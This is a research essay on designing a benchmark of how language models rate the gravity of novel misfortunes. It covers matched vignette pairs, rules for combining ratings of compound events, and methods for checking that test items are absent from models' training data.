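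Each text is 41 words long and ends with something the man doesn't know. In the mild version, his brother has emigrated. If the brother had disappeared instead, the man might have hoped that the unsigned cards came from him, and the discovery would no longer be mild. Both versions mention a brother so that a model can't tell them apart by the word "brother".

None of the texts contains words such as "cruel" or "heartbroken", which would give the answer away. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers of moral test cases do much of the work of judging what matters for the reader. They use verbs such as "steal" or "save", keep only the details that matter, and end on an explicit dilemma. Even a neutral detail can be a hint, because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. Wording can't always be neutral, though, because some distressing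 words, such as "disappeared", state what happened.

A neutral text can leave out a consequence that only some readers will think of. The man probably stopped searching for his brother once the letters came. A second version of the item can add the sentence "Because of the letters, he stopped searching." If a model's rating matches people's only when this sentence is present, the model probably failed to infer the consequence. The mild version needs an extra sentence of the same length, so that length doesn't become a clue.

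The familiar controls show how well the model handles the format when the subject is well documented. In an invented example, people rate the affair 75 and the party 5, and the letters 80 and the cards 10, so the gap in each pair is 70. A model that reproduces the first gap but rates the letters 55 and the cards 35 has lost most of the distinction in the novel pair. If it rates the letters 95 and the cards 25, it has kept the whole gap and added 15 points to both, perhaps because they seem strange. Comparing only the grave items would not separate these two errors.

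A full set also needs pairs that differ in wording but are about equally grave. The letters and the affair may form such a pair, if raters agree. Without these pairs, the set would contain only similarly worded situations that differ in gravity, and a model could do well by reacting strongly to every small edit. A model could also do well by giving everything the same score if the set contained only pairs of similar gravity.

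Both mistakes are realistic. GPT-4o-mini barely reacted to changes that reversed the meaning of a moral scenario. When rewording kept the meaning, Kauf and colleagues found that the models' probabilities carried over well from active to passive sentences but less well to synonyms, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The instructor purchased the computer". *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares models' instant answers with their reasoned ones, checks the effect of wording directly by including ten moral scenarios in two equivalent wordings each.

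The situations should also cover the whole scale, so that a model can't score well just by telling bad from harmless, as it could with the original moral scenarios. For a situation in the middle of the scale, the neighbours could write to the man pretending to be an old classmate he had once liked. The writer guesses how grave each situation is only to plan the set, and its final place on the scale comes from the human ratings.

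### Twelve vignettes from an unpublished database

Kilov and colleagues used a similar method to test moral judgment. They asked people and six models to say what mattered morally in a short story, how much each point mattered and why, what the character should do, and what else they would want to know. Other people then compared the answers two at a time and picked the better one in each of these respects.

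The first experiment used 12 published stories, and raters judged four of the models better than ordinary people at spotting what mattered. For the second, Kilov and colleagues picked 30 stories from an unpublished database of 351. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and surround the important facts with irrelevant ones, and an expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. In one, a man who has just read a book about octopus intelligence sits down to his grandmother's birthday dinner, and she proudly serves him grilled octopus.

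This time no model did significantly better than people at spotting what mattered, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results changed the most. Its published scores imply that its answers would beat the human ones in about 53% of comparisons on the old stories and 41% on the new ones. The human answers were hard to beat because each was the best of several for its story, but that was true in both experiments.

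The drop can't be attributed to novelty alone. The new stories also had less loaded language and more irrelevant detail, which might make a model miss the point of even a familiar story. The raters changed too, from mostly North Americans to mostly Britons. A gravity test can avoid the problem of irrelevant detail by including the same amount in the familiar controls and the novel situations, or by leaving it out of both.

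More importantly, an unpublished story isn't necessarily about a novel situation. Others of the 12 texts describe familiar ones: a dying woman asks her grandson to have her life support switched off, a girl steals a pack of gum, and a woman learns that one friend has slept with another friend's boyfriend. The octopus dinner comes closest to being novel. All 12 texts are now in the appendix of the published paper, so later models may be exposed to them.

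### Human and model authors

GPT-4o was also one of the six models in the test, so it was tested on stories it had edited. That may not matter much when the editing is light, but it would matter more if a model had invented the situations, which is a tempting option when a test needs many of them. *Right vs. Right* (2024) used two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to write all 1,730 of its ethical dilemmas. It included the second model partly for variety and partly to reduce the risk that a model would do better on its own material.

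Model-written stories are very similar to one another. In a short story by Franz Kafka, a man who is late for a train asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story's opening and asked for 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery. A reader who saw only one of these endings might think it was original.

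Newer models also tend to write similar stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared short stories that people had posted on a forum in response to 44 writing prompts with stories that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote to the same prompts. Human judges read one story and chose which of two others was closer to it in plot and theme. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a different model and a person, the judges picked the other model's story 91% of the time. An automatic method that agreed with the judges in 82% of cases showed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor making their word choice more random helped much.

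This evidence suggests that a second model adds less variety than the *Right vs. Right* dilemmas needed. A hundred predicaments from two models might amount to only a dozen distinct ones, repeated with different names and superficial details. They would probably also resemble stories in the models' training data, which would make them poor candidates for novel situations. This resemblance is an inference, since neither study measured how close the stories were to the training text.

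The comparison slightly overstates how original human authors are. D K and Hatzel used only stories with at least 100 upvotes, which may favour original ones. The stories also came from many forum users, whereas one person writing a whole test might repeat themselves too. Human authors don't always try to be original, either. The experimenter who wrote the 100 scenarios for *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* drew on well-known philosophy, including the trolley problem, which models have surely read a lot about.

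Some researchers combine human and model writing. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 and human editors to produce 50 variants of each of six actions, such as stealing or killing to protect someone. In one variant, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. This is a good way to find out how context changes a judgment, but because the 300 variants share only six actions, they are far from being 300 novel situations.

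For a gravity test, it is probably safest to have many people write a few situations each, and to use models only for trimming and neutral wording. A model can also help weed out obvious ideas. Xu and colleagues measure how predictable a plot element is by its "echo", the share of a model's continuations that contain something similar. They score the element by taking the negative logarithm of that share. An element that appears in 50 of 100 continuations scores −ln 0.50, or about 0.7, and one that appears in 2 of 100 scores about 3.9. Their full score averages these values over openings of different lengths and gives shorter openings more weight.

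A tester could give a model the first two sentences about the man and his letters and ask for 100 endings. If the neighbours turn out to have written the letters in a third of the endings, the idea is too obvious to use. If they never do, the situation passes a first screening, though it could still be in the training text. The score also rises moderately with how surprising people find a passage, so an author who selects for high scores will tend to choose stranger situations too. The author will then need an equally surprising mild version of each grave situation.

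## Combining familiar misfortunes into compound situations

An author who runs out of stories like the one about the letters can write compound situations, which join two or more familiar events in a combination that nobody has described before. The 43 events on the life-events scale form 903 pairs and 12,341 sets of three, and probably nobody has written about most of the sets of three.

However, a rater may not need to think about the combination. Suppose a woman's husband divorces her and her employer dismisses her in the same month. Someone who knows how grave each event is can combine the two ratings by a rule, and so can a model that has only read about the events separately. Rating the combination would then take only retrieval and arithmetic, even if the combination were new.

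### Rules for putting two ratings together

On the 1967 scale, divorce has a weight of 73 and dismissal 47. These weights measure readjustment rather than gravity, but they can serve as example ratings for the arithmetic. In these formulas, *a* is the rating of the graver event and *b* the rating of the milder one, both from 0 to 100.

| Rule | Formula | Divorce and dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | a + b | 120 |
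| Averaging | (a + b) / 2 | 60 |
| Worst event only | a | 73 |
| Remaining range | a + b × (100 − a) / 100 | 73 + 47 × 0.27 ≈ 86 |

The scale's own rule is to add the ratings, but the divorce (73) and the dismissal (47) add up to 120, and a rating can't go above 100. Averaging keeps the result on the scale but implies that losing her job makes the woman's divorce less grave. Under the remaining-range rule, the divorce takes up 73 of the 100 points and the dismissal adds 47% of the remaining 27, for a total of about 86. The order doesn't matter, and the total can't exceed 100 however many misfortunes are combined.

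A tester who wants to add ratings also has to know that the distances between them are right, as well as their order. *Measurement of Stress* (Birnbaum and Sotoodeh, 1991) illustrates this with two people. One has had a vacation, a change in eating habits and a child leaving home, for a total of 13 + 15 + 29 = 57. The other has lost a close friend, rated 37. Squaring every rating keeps the events in the same order but changes the totals to 1,235 and 1,369, so the bereaved person now has the higher total.

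Health researchers have the same problem when a patient has two illnesses. They give each condition a "utility", where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, and then have to work out a value for the pair. Barra, Augestad and colleagues (2015), in *Examining the relationship between health-related quality of life and increasing numbers*, report no consensus on how to do this. The suggested rules include adding, multiplying, and taking the better or the worse of the two.

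Multiplying utilities is equivalent to the remaining-range rule. If divorce and dismissal were illnesses with utilities of 0.27 and 0.53, the product would be 0.14, a loss of 0.86. Flanagan, McIntosh and colleagues (2006), in *Deriving utility scores for co-morbid conditions*, call the rule popular and convenient, but note that nobody had formally tested it. The rule did well in *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, a study of a rare inherited illness. For severe disease with both kidney failure and cardiovascular disease, adding the losses gave a utility of −0.042, or worse than death, while multiplying the utilities gave 0.017. For combinations that an online survey had also valued, multiplying came closer to the survey's values than adding did. The comparison did not include the worst-condition rule.

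### How people rate two misfortunes at once

Birnbaum and Sotoodeh had 95 students in California rate the stress of 15 events from the life-events scale, from 0 (no stress at all) to 100 (maximal stress). The students rated each event alone, then in combinations: 56 pairs and 28 sets of three. Stress is not quite the same as gravity, but this is the closest human evidence there is on compound misfortunes.

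Adding failed. The worst event in a combination counted for much more than the mildest, and extra events added far less than they scored alone. For pairs, the equation that Birnbaum and Sotoodeh fitted to the ratings comes down to this:

rating of the pair ≈ 0.96 × graver event + 0.21 × milder event + 0.8

Their equation gives divorce a rating of about 65, dismissal about 56, and the two together 75, so the dismissal adds only 10 points. Adding the two ratings would give 121, averaging them would give 61, and the remaining-range rule would give 85. A change in eating habits, rated 19 alone, adds about 5 points to Christmas, 2 to a divorce and 1 to the death of a spouse. These are fitted values, which correlated at 0.987 with the students' raw averages.

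In a later exchange over the same events, *Psychophysical Scaling of Stressful Life Events* objects that neither these weights nor the 1967 ones predicted the physical symptoms of 115 students better than counting the events did. This matters for forecasting illness, but a gravity test has to predict ratings rather than symptoms.

Other experiments suggest that a second misfortune can even lower the rating. Seta, Haire and Seta (2008), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, asked 20 students to think and write about unpleasant events and then rate how negative they felt, from 0 to 100. A serious event, either an argument with a partner or major car trouble, averaged 59.2. A serious event plus getting food on one's shirt averaged 47.05, and 15 of the 20 said they would choose the pair. In another of their experiments, with 64 students, each person saw only one of four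 conditions:

| Events | Average negativity |
|---|---|
| Academic probation | 63.25 |
| One minor event, such as a lukewarm shower | 25.33 |
| Academic probation and one minor event | 35.76 |
| Six minor events | 55.44 |

Seta and colleagues conclude that people both average and add, and lean towards averaging when the events differ a lot in size. Neither rule is enough alone, because averaging can't explain why six minor events felt so much worse than one, and adding would have put the six at 152.

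Students probably judged probation plus a lukewarm shower to be less bad than probation alone because writing about the shower drew their attention away from the probation. Nobody in either experiment rated the same serious event both with and without a minor one, whereas Birnbaum and Sotoodeh's students rated every event and every combination. Someone who has rated divorce at 65 will hesitate to rate divorce plus a new diet at 50. The later experiments had small samples, but they suggest that the rule people appear to follow may depend on whether the same people rate the parts and the whole.

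Judgments of wrongdoing look more like those of Birnbaum and Sotoodeh's students. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), two groups of 100 and 38 students rated pairs of bad acts, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. Averages of the separate ratings correlated with the ratings of the pairs at 0.94 and 0.95. These correlations don't prove that people average, because when one act was much worse than the other, the pair's rating fell closer to the worse act than an average would. In the larger group, 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern individually. One explanation Birnbaum offers is that a serious act leaves less room for interpretation than a mild one, so it has more influence on the judgment.

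The correlation was still high because any rule that makes the pair worse whenever either act gets worse will correlate well with the ratings. To find out which rule people use, a tester has to look at the cases where the rules disagree. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, again rejected adding and averaging with fixed weights in a study of how willing people were to take a new COVID-19 vaccine given its price, risks and effectiveness.

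The tester should therefore not pick a rule for combining ratings in advance. People can rate a few dozen pairs of unrelated misfortunes, and each misfortune separately, and the tester can fit whatever rule best predicts the ratings of the pairs. That rule can then predict the gravity of every other compound situation from the separate ratings of its parts. This prediction is called the sum-of-parts baseline, though the best rule probably won't be a sum. If a model's judgments are no more accurate than this baseline, they may reflect no understanding of the combination.

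### Ten models judge people by two acts

Language models also seem to combine judgments largely by rule. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Moral Composition Arena, a test of how models judge a person who has done two things. The test concerns moral character, not gravity, so it applies to gravity only by analogy.

The test first shows a model two people, each described by a single act, and asks which is morally better. From many such choices Zhang and colleagues calculated an Elo rating for each of 229 acts. Elo ratings come from chess. Every act starts at 1000, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, more of them if the win was unexpected:

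expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected score)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If two acts are both rated 1000, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1016 and the loser drops to 984. An act rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, so it gains only about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

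A language model also labelled each of the 229 acts as an extreme virtue, a minor virtue, neutral, a minor wrong or an extreme wrong. Its label matched the median label of three human annotators for 207 of them. Zhang and colleagues then took 20 acts, one for each non-neutral label in each of five areas of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). They paired each act with every act from a different area, making 160 two-act profiles. The models compared these profiles, and each profile got its own Elo rating. In May 2026, ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 29,134 choices in total.

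If a model simply adds the ratings of two acts, their sum should predict its rating of a person who did both. The sums predicted these ratings fairly well, explaining 73% of the variance on average and between 56% and 80% for individual models. Some of the remaining variance must be noise, because each profile appeared in only 15 comparisons.

But the models also gave extra weight to extreme acts. Zhang and colleagues compared people who had one extreme virtue and one minor wrong with people who had two minor virtues. For example, one person in the first group pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car, and had drinks with a colleague during work hours without telling the boss. One person in the second group enforced a rule and gave a homeless person a spare sandwich. The summed ratings of the two groups were almost equal (2119.0 and 2120.1), so a model that added the ratings should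 score the groups about the same. The first group scored 35 points higher on average, and it scored higher in all ten models.

The lead is modest, as 35 points correspond to an expected score of 0.55. The agreement of all ten models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they judged the same pairs of profiles in the same order, so a profile with easy opponents would have done too well in every model. Some acts also won or lost every comparison, and a rating based on wins can't show how far above or below the others such an act is. If the ratings understate the rescue from the burning car, a model that simply adds the two acts would produce the same lead. Zhang and colleagues dropped the profiles containing such acts, and the lead grew to 42.6 points, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule out milder compression at the ends of the scale. The test also can't distinguish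 adding from averaging, because every person has exactly two acts and the average is always half the sum.

Zhang and colleagues also gave ten of the comparisons to 25 people. In five of them, one profile described a plainly better person, and 91% of people's choices matched the profile the models rated higher. The other five compared a profile with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong to one with two minor virtues. All ten models rated the same profile higher in each of these, but people were divided, with 14 to 18 of the 25 agreeing with the models.

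This contrast is better read as a sign that asking ten models doesn't produce the spread of opinion that asking 25 people does. A model's rating sums up many choices, whereas each person made one choice per comparison, and the majority of people sided with the models on all five.

The models' emphasis on extreme acts roughly resembles what older studies found in people. In 1974, Riskey and Birnbaum asked people to judge someone who had done both good and bad deeds. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the worst deed dominated the judgment, and good deeds only partly made up for it. Richey, Koenigs and colleagues (*Negative salience in impressions of character*, 1975) similarly found that mixed good and bad actions usually left a worse impression than averaging predicts.

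If models treat misfortunes as they treat moral acts, the sum of the events' separate severities would be too weak a baseline. A model could beat it by giving more weight to the worst event, as Birnbaum and Sotoodeh's students did, without accounting for how the events affect each other.

### Events that change each other

One of the 160 profiles combines a judge who consistently follows the law despite death threats with a judge who takes bribes and sends innocent people to jail. No rule can combine these descriptions sensibly, because the bribes either make the first one false or make the judge a hypocrite. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to create such cases, but these are the ones worth having in a gravity test, because the rater has to work out how one event affects the other.

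People do respond to relations of this kind. In *Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010), a history of fighting drug use among teenagers made participants more willing to excuse a man's sexual harassment, but a history of fighting sexual harassment did not, because it made him look like a hypocrite. The two good deeds might well get similar ratings on their own.

Misfortunes can cancel each other, make each other worse or change each other's meaning. Here is an example of each, with a control that changes one detail to remove the link.

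| Relation | Compound situation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels | A woman loses her sense of smell for good. A month later, a sewage works opens beside the flat she rents. | She loses the feeling in her left foot instead. |
| Worsens | An operation leaves a man unable to speak for three months. In the first week he breaks both wrists. | He breaks both ankles instead. |
| Changes the meaning | A man's mother has dementia and tells everyone that he is not her son. A hospital then informs him that it gave his parents the wrong baby. | She tells everyone that her flat is not hers instead. |

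Suppose people rate losing the sense of smell at 45 and living beside a sewage works at 50. The formula fitted to the students' ratings predicts a baseline of 58 for the two together. If people rate the compound at 47, which is 11 points lower, they have noticed that someone with no sense of smell can't smell the sewage. For the man who can't speak, suppose people rate the operation at 55 and the broken wrists at 50. The baseline is 64, but people might rate the compound at 80 because he can't write instead of speaking. A model that answers 58 and 64 has probably applied a rule, while one that answers 47 and 80 has probably accounted for how the misfortunes affect each other, as people did.

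The controls show whether the link between the misfortunes moved the ratings. Broken ankles may be more or less grave than broken wrists, so people must also rate the parts of the control separately. The tester then compares how far each version's rating departs from its own baseline. If people also rate the man with broken ankles 16 points above his baseline, the wrists were not the reason, and the fitted rule's predictions may be too low for this sort of pair.

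The third example is harder to predict. The man had taken his mother's words for a symptom, but they turn out to be true, and perhaps she had always known. Some people will think this makes the discovery worse, and others will find it a comfort to learn she had not simply forgotten him. If the ratings split like that, the average will be near the baseline, so the tester should look at the individual ratings before concluding that the events don't interact.

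Research on life events offers few ready-made examples, partly because researchers have excluded them. Birnbaum and Sotoodeh avoided pairing divorce with the death of a spouse, since such combinations "create unusual but interpretable scenarios". In a milder case they mention, a child leaving home should add less stress for a prisoner than for anyone else, because separation from family is already part of what makes jail stressful. Their equation has no term for such overlaps, yet it fitted the ratings well. That is encouraging for the use of a simple rule on ordinary pairs, but it is little evidence about how the rule would do on pairs like the sewage works and the lost sense of smell, which an author would choose because the rule should fail on them.

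A compound situation also isn't novel just because its misfortunes interact. In O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, and he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Each sale makes the other spouse's gift useless, but a model could retrieve that from many summaries of the story. Everyday interactions are just as familiar, and many people have written about losing a job after a divorce, when one income already has to pay for two homes. The three examples in the table would need the same check as any other candidate.

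A set of compounds should also contain about as many that are milder than the baseline as graver. People writing compounds will tend to think first of misfortunes that make each other worse, and if those dominate the set, a model could beat the baseline by adding ten points to every score.

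## Checking that a situation is absent from the training text

An author's belief that a situation is new is weak evidence, because nobody has read the trillions of words a model learns from. If a search turns up an equivalent story, the tester should drop the item. If it finds nothing, an equivalent may still exist somewhere the search didn't reach, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the tester searched.

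### Searching for the words

The weakest check is to search for an item's exact phrases. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a free search engine for four public collections of training text, totalling about 5 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there, so all the places where the text reads "letters from his brother" are next to each other. To find a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle of the list, then keeps halving what remains. For a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 41 steps, and counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

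A count of zero for a long phrase is weak evidence that the situation is absent. Liu and colleagues took documents that were not in a collection of 360 billion tokens and measured, at each token, how much of the text just before it appeared word for word in the collection. The median match was six tokens. A search for the whole 41-word text about the letters would therefore find nothing even if a hundred novels had the same plot. A search for the text about the affair would probably find nothing either, although affairs are among the best-documented misfortunes.

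Searching for several short phrases at once is more useful. Infini-gram can retrieve documents that contain, say, "his brother" or "her brother", together with "letters" and either spelling of "neighbours". The tester then has to read those documents. But this search would miss a story in which villagers send telegrams in the name of a missing daughter.

A related tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), starts from a model's answer and finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the training data. It traces the answers of Olmo models, whose developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. The tool keeps the stretches with the rarest combinations of words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens, and shows up to ten source documents for each. A bare rating such as 72 appears on too many pages to trace, so the tester would have to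 ask the model to explain its rating. If the explanation shares an unusual phrase with an advice column, the column is worth reading to see whether it describes the situation being tested.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not occur as a whole anywhere in the training text. Liu and colleagues also warn against assuming that a retrieved document caused the model's answer.

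OLMoTrace can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after researchers renamed the variables in computer code, OLMoTrace's matches for passages of more than 15 tokens broke into short pieces that many documents share. The true source no longer ranked first. Changing the brother to a sister and the letters to emails would probably hide a story in the same way.

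Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this tool to moral judgment, its closest use to the present subject. In *One Model, Many Morals*, they traced more than 26,000 model responses about moral problems and found that only about 3% of the text overlapped word for word with training data. They conclude that models abstract from what they have read instead of reproducing it. The low overlap suggests that the models weren't copying sentences. But a model could retrieve the judgment that an affair is devastating and reword it, and phrase matching would miss the reuse.

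### Searching for the meaning

To find a story told in other words, a tester can use embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, such that passages with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but for the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the fraction is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

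In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data this way for tasks equivalent to those in four well-known tests. They covered all of the post-training data, which teaches a model to follow instructions, but only a random 1% of the larger pretraining data, from which it first learns language. Even so, computing the embeddings took about two days on eight high-end processors.

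Spiesberger and colleagues generally count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For two of the tests, both on programming, they took up to 100 of the closest matches to each item from each of five datasets. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged whether the training task in each pair was the same as the test task or a broader version whose solution would also solve it. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted.

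| | MBPP (short Python exercises) | CodeForces (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Items with at least one semantic duplicate | 100% | 75.9% |
| Duplicates caught by the best single filter | 0.27% | 6.5% |
| Duplicates caught by all the filters together | 0.57% | 10.9% |

The filters include those that developers use to keep test items out of their training data, plus some standard alternatives. Nearly all look for shared strings of text. The best-performing one, OpenAI's method for GPT-4, looks for shared strings of 50 characters. A developer's statement that it has filtered out test items therefore gives little assurance that equivalent items are gone.

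The search had to go beyond the closest match, which was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. Similarity was also a poor substitute for the judge. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but 15% to 40% of pairs above 0.8 were not duplicates either. For the letters, the closest passages might well be about brothers who write to each other without deceiving anyone, which would not be the same situation.

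The judge made mistakes too, mostly by missing duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues checked it against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates, but missed about 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a broader version of the test problem.

These are programming tasks, where two problems can have exactly the same solution. Misfortunes seldom match so exactly, so the 76% and 100% are not estimates of how many invented predicaments would have duplicates. MuSR, another of the four tests, more closely resembles a set of predicaments because it consists of long invented murder mysteries. Its highest similarity was only about 0.4, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates when they read the matches.

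A search of a 1% sample of the pretraining data can easily miss a rare story. If only one passage in the full collection contains it, the sample will miss it 99% of the time. If 100 passages do, the chance of missing them all is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 passages to bring that below 5%. For a gravity test, which might have only 200 items, it would be sensible to combine a phrase search of the full collection with an embedding search of a sample.

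The familiar controls, the affair and the surprise party, can show whether the search works. It should find duplicates of both within minutes. If it doesn't, finding no duplicates of the letters is no evidence that they are new.

### When duplicates help with other items

A duplicate in the training text may inflate scores on other test items as well as the one it matches. Spiesberger and colleagues split the 250 murder mysteries in half and wrote new versions of one half, changing the story but keeping the answers and the essential reasoning. After further training on these versions, Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%, and it rose as much on the other half. Its score on a different set of mysteries didn't change, but that comparison shows little because the score was close to chance.

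They also tried a more realistic dose, with four duplicates of each mystery in 10,000 training examples, a rate they had estimated from the Python exercises. Three models then scored about 10 or 11 points higher on the untouched half than the same models did after training without duplicates. (For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from a fall in the score of the model trained without them.)

The effect wasn't universal, since reworded logic puzzles barely raised scores on other logic puzzles, and one kind of rewording lowered them. Duplicates of the Python exercises also raised scores on a second programming test, which looks more like learning to program than learning the patterns of one test.

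Nobody has repeated the experiment with judgments of gravity, and the result may not carry over, since a mystery can be solved by a method and a predicament may not be. If it does carry over, a few leaked situations could improve a model's ratings of the rest, including those that resemble nothing in its training text. This would be most likely if all the situations followed one pattern, such as a well-meant deception that comes to light after many years, which is another reason a test needs situations by several authors. Withholding half of the situations would also not protect them from this effect if the other half were published.

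### What would settle the gravity of the letters

For gravity, a training passage should count as a semantic duplicate if knowing how grave its situation was is enough to rate the new one. The passage has to describe a loss that matters for the same reasons and reveal how bad that loss was, for example through what the person did next or what others wrote about it. A flood and a divorce may both score 65 without being duplicates, because knowing how grave the flood was doesn't tell anyone how grave the divorce is.

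The letters are grave for several reasons. The man confided in the wrong people for eleven years, his neighbours all knew, and his brother may be dead. Here is how some familiar stories compare:

| Training passage | What it shares with the letters | Does it settle their gravity? |
|---|---|---|
| A family fakes letters from a dead son, and his mother finds out | False letters, a kind motive, the discovery | Probably, although she learns that he is dead |
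| An impostor takes the place of a missing husband | A false relative, trust in the wrong person | Possibly, if the passage dwells on the betrayal |
| A woman learns that a friend invented her online boyfriend | Years of messages from someone she knows | Possibly, but nobody is missing |
| A wife conceals an affair for eleven years | A long deception | No, because the loss is different |
| A family never learns what became of a missing child | The uncertainty | No, because nobody deceived them |

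Letters written in the name of an absent person may well fail the check, because similar stories are fairly well known. In the film "Dear Frankie", a mother writes to her son pretending to be his absent father, and in sixteenth-century France a man lived with Martin Guerre's wife for about three years, posing as the missing Guerre.

An author could keep the idea by changing what the man loses. Suppose the brother comes home after eleven years, and the man finds that he misses the brother he knew from the letters. Stories about faked letters would then be much less help in judging how grave the loss is, because most of them are about the deception. The author would have to search again for the new version.

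A language model can sift thousands of passages for close matches, but people should make the final decision, because deciding whether one story settles the gravity of another is itself a judgment of gravity, the ability under test. Several people could each read the item beside its closest passages and decide separately, before seeing anyone's ratings. They will disagree about the middle rows of the table, so it is better to record how many of them call a passage a duplicate than to force a yes or no. The analysis can also use this count later as a degree of novelty.

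### Models with undisclosed training data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish what their models learn from. Searching public collections is still worthwhile, since a story that is common on the web has probably reached these models too. But finding nothing is weaker evidence that a situation is absent than it is for Olmo, because the companies also use data that isn't public. Spiesberger and colleagues also note that developers now often deliberately generate reworded copies of training material.

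One precaution is to write the items after the model's cutoff, the date of the most recent text in its training data. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did something similar with real dilemmas, collecting 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, after the cutoff of the GPT models they tested. The posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. As with items about recent events, a late date doesn't rule out older equivalents, so the tester still has to search for them.

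The tester also has to keep the items private, which takes more than keeping them off websites. Anyone who sends an item to a company's model gives the company a copy, so the tester should check that the terms of service forbid training on it. Human raters also see the items, and may repeat a memorable one online or paste it into a chatbot. If the tester publishes an item as an example, it can't be used in later tests, because newer models may have trained on it.

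The last precaution is to ask the model whether it recognises the text. Models are trained on a great deal of Reddit, including r/AmITheAsshole, so Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each post from that forum without its jargon and layout. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling seemed to come from r/AmITheAsshole, and kept only the 1,618 posts (7.2%) for which it never answered yes.

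If the cutoff date is right, the model had never read any of these posts, so the low figure can't show how much it had memorised. It must have recognised the kind of story, such as a sister who wants money for graduate school. The question therefore gives false alarms about memory, but it can still help find conventional plots. If a model attributes an invented predicament to an advice forum, the author has reason to look for similar ones there.

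This check is much less useful for showing that an item is absent from the training text. A model can draw on a text without being able to identify its source. GPT-4o-mini did the screening for all ten models in the main comparison, and another model might have been trained on posts that GPT-4o-mini failed to recognise. Keeping only the posts it never flagged may also have left an unrepresentative selection of disputes.

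A tester who asks the model whether it recognises the novel situations should also ask about the familiar controls and some published stories that the model has almost certainly read. If the model claims to recognise as many of the novel situations as of the published stories, its answers are useless as evidence of memory. If it recognises the stories but not the novel situations, that is weak evidence that the situations are absent from the training text.

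### How long a situation stays new

Even if an item passes every check, later models may be trained on it. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues published MoralChoice, which includes 680 dilemmas without an obvious answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) bases its test on MoralChoice, partly because the collection "introduces novel dilemmas", unlike much-discussed ones such as the trolley problem. But only one of the 22 models tested, Llama 2, had a training cutoff before MoralChoice came out, so the other 21 could have been trained on it.

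Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge this in a footnote. They consider the dilemmas safe because they found no widespread discussion of them online and no stock answers. That lowers the risk, since a model learns more from a thousand arguments about a dilemma than from one copy of it. But a model could also get answers from the collection's labels, which show which actions break a moral rule, or from later studies that reuse the dilemmas and publish new versions, as Sauter and Schirmer do themselves.

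Some of the dilemmas were hardly novel in 2023 either. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Many thrillers have that plot, though the wording may have been new. Sauter and Schirmer use "novel" to mean only that people haven't discussed the dilemma much.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* is more cautious about its own 100 scenarios. It says releasing them carries a small risk of leakage into training data, but advises against treating results from models after 2026 as evidence about unseen material. It also says there is no clean way to tell a memorised answer from a reasoned one for the classic scenarios.

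Spiesberger and colleagues recommend tests that their makers keep updating, or that draw items at random from a growing pool. For a test of gravity, this would mean writing new pairs for each generation of models and having people rate them, which is expensive. The tester can publish the old pairs once they are out of use, so others can see what the test contained.

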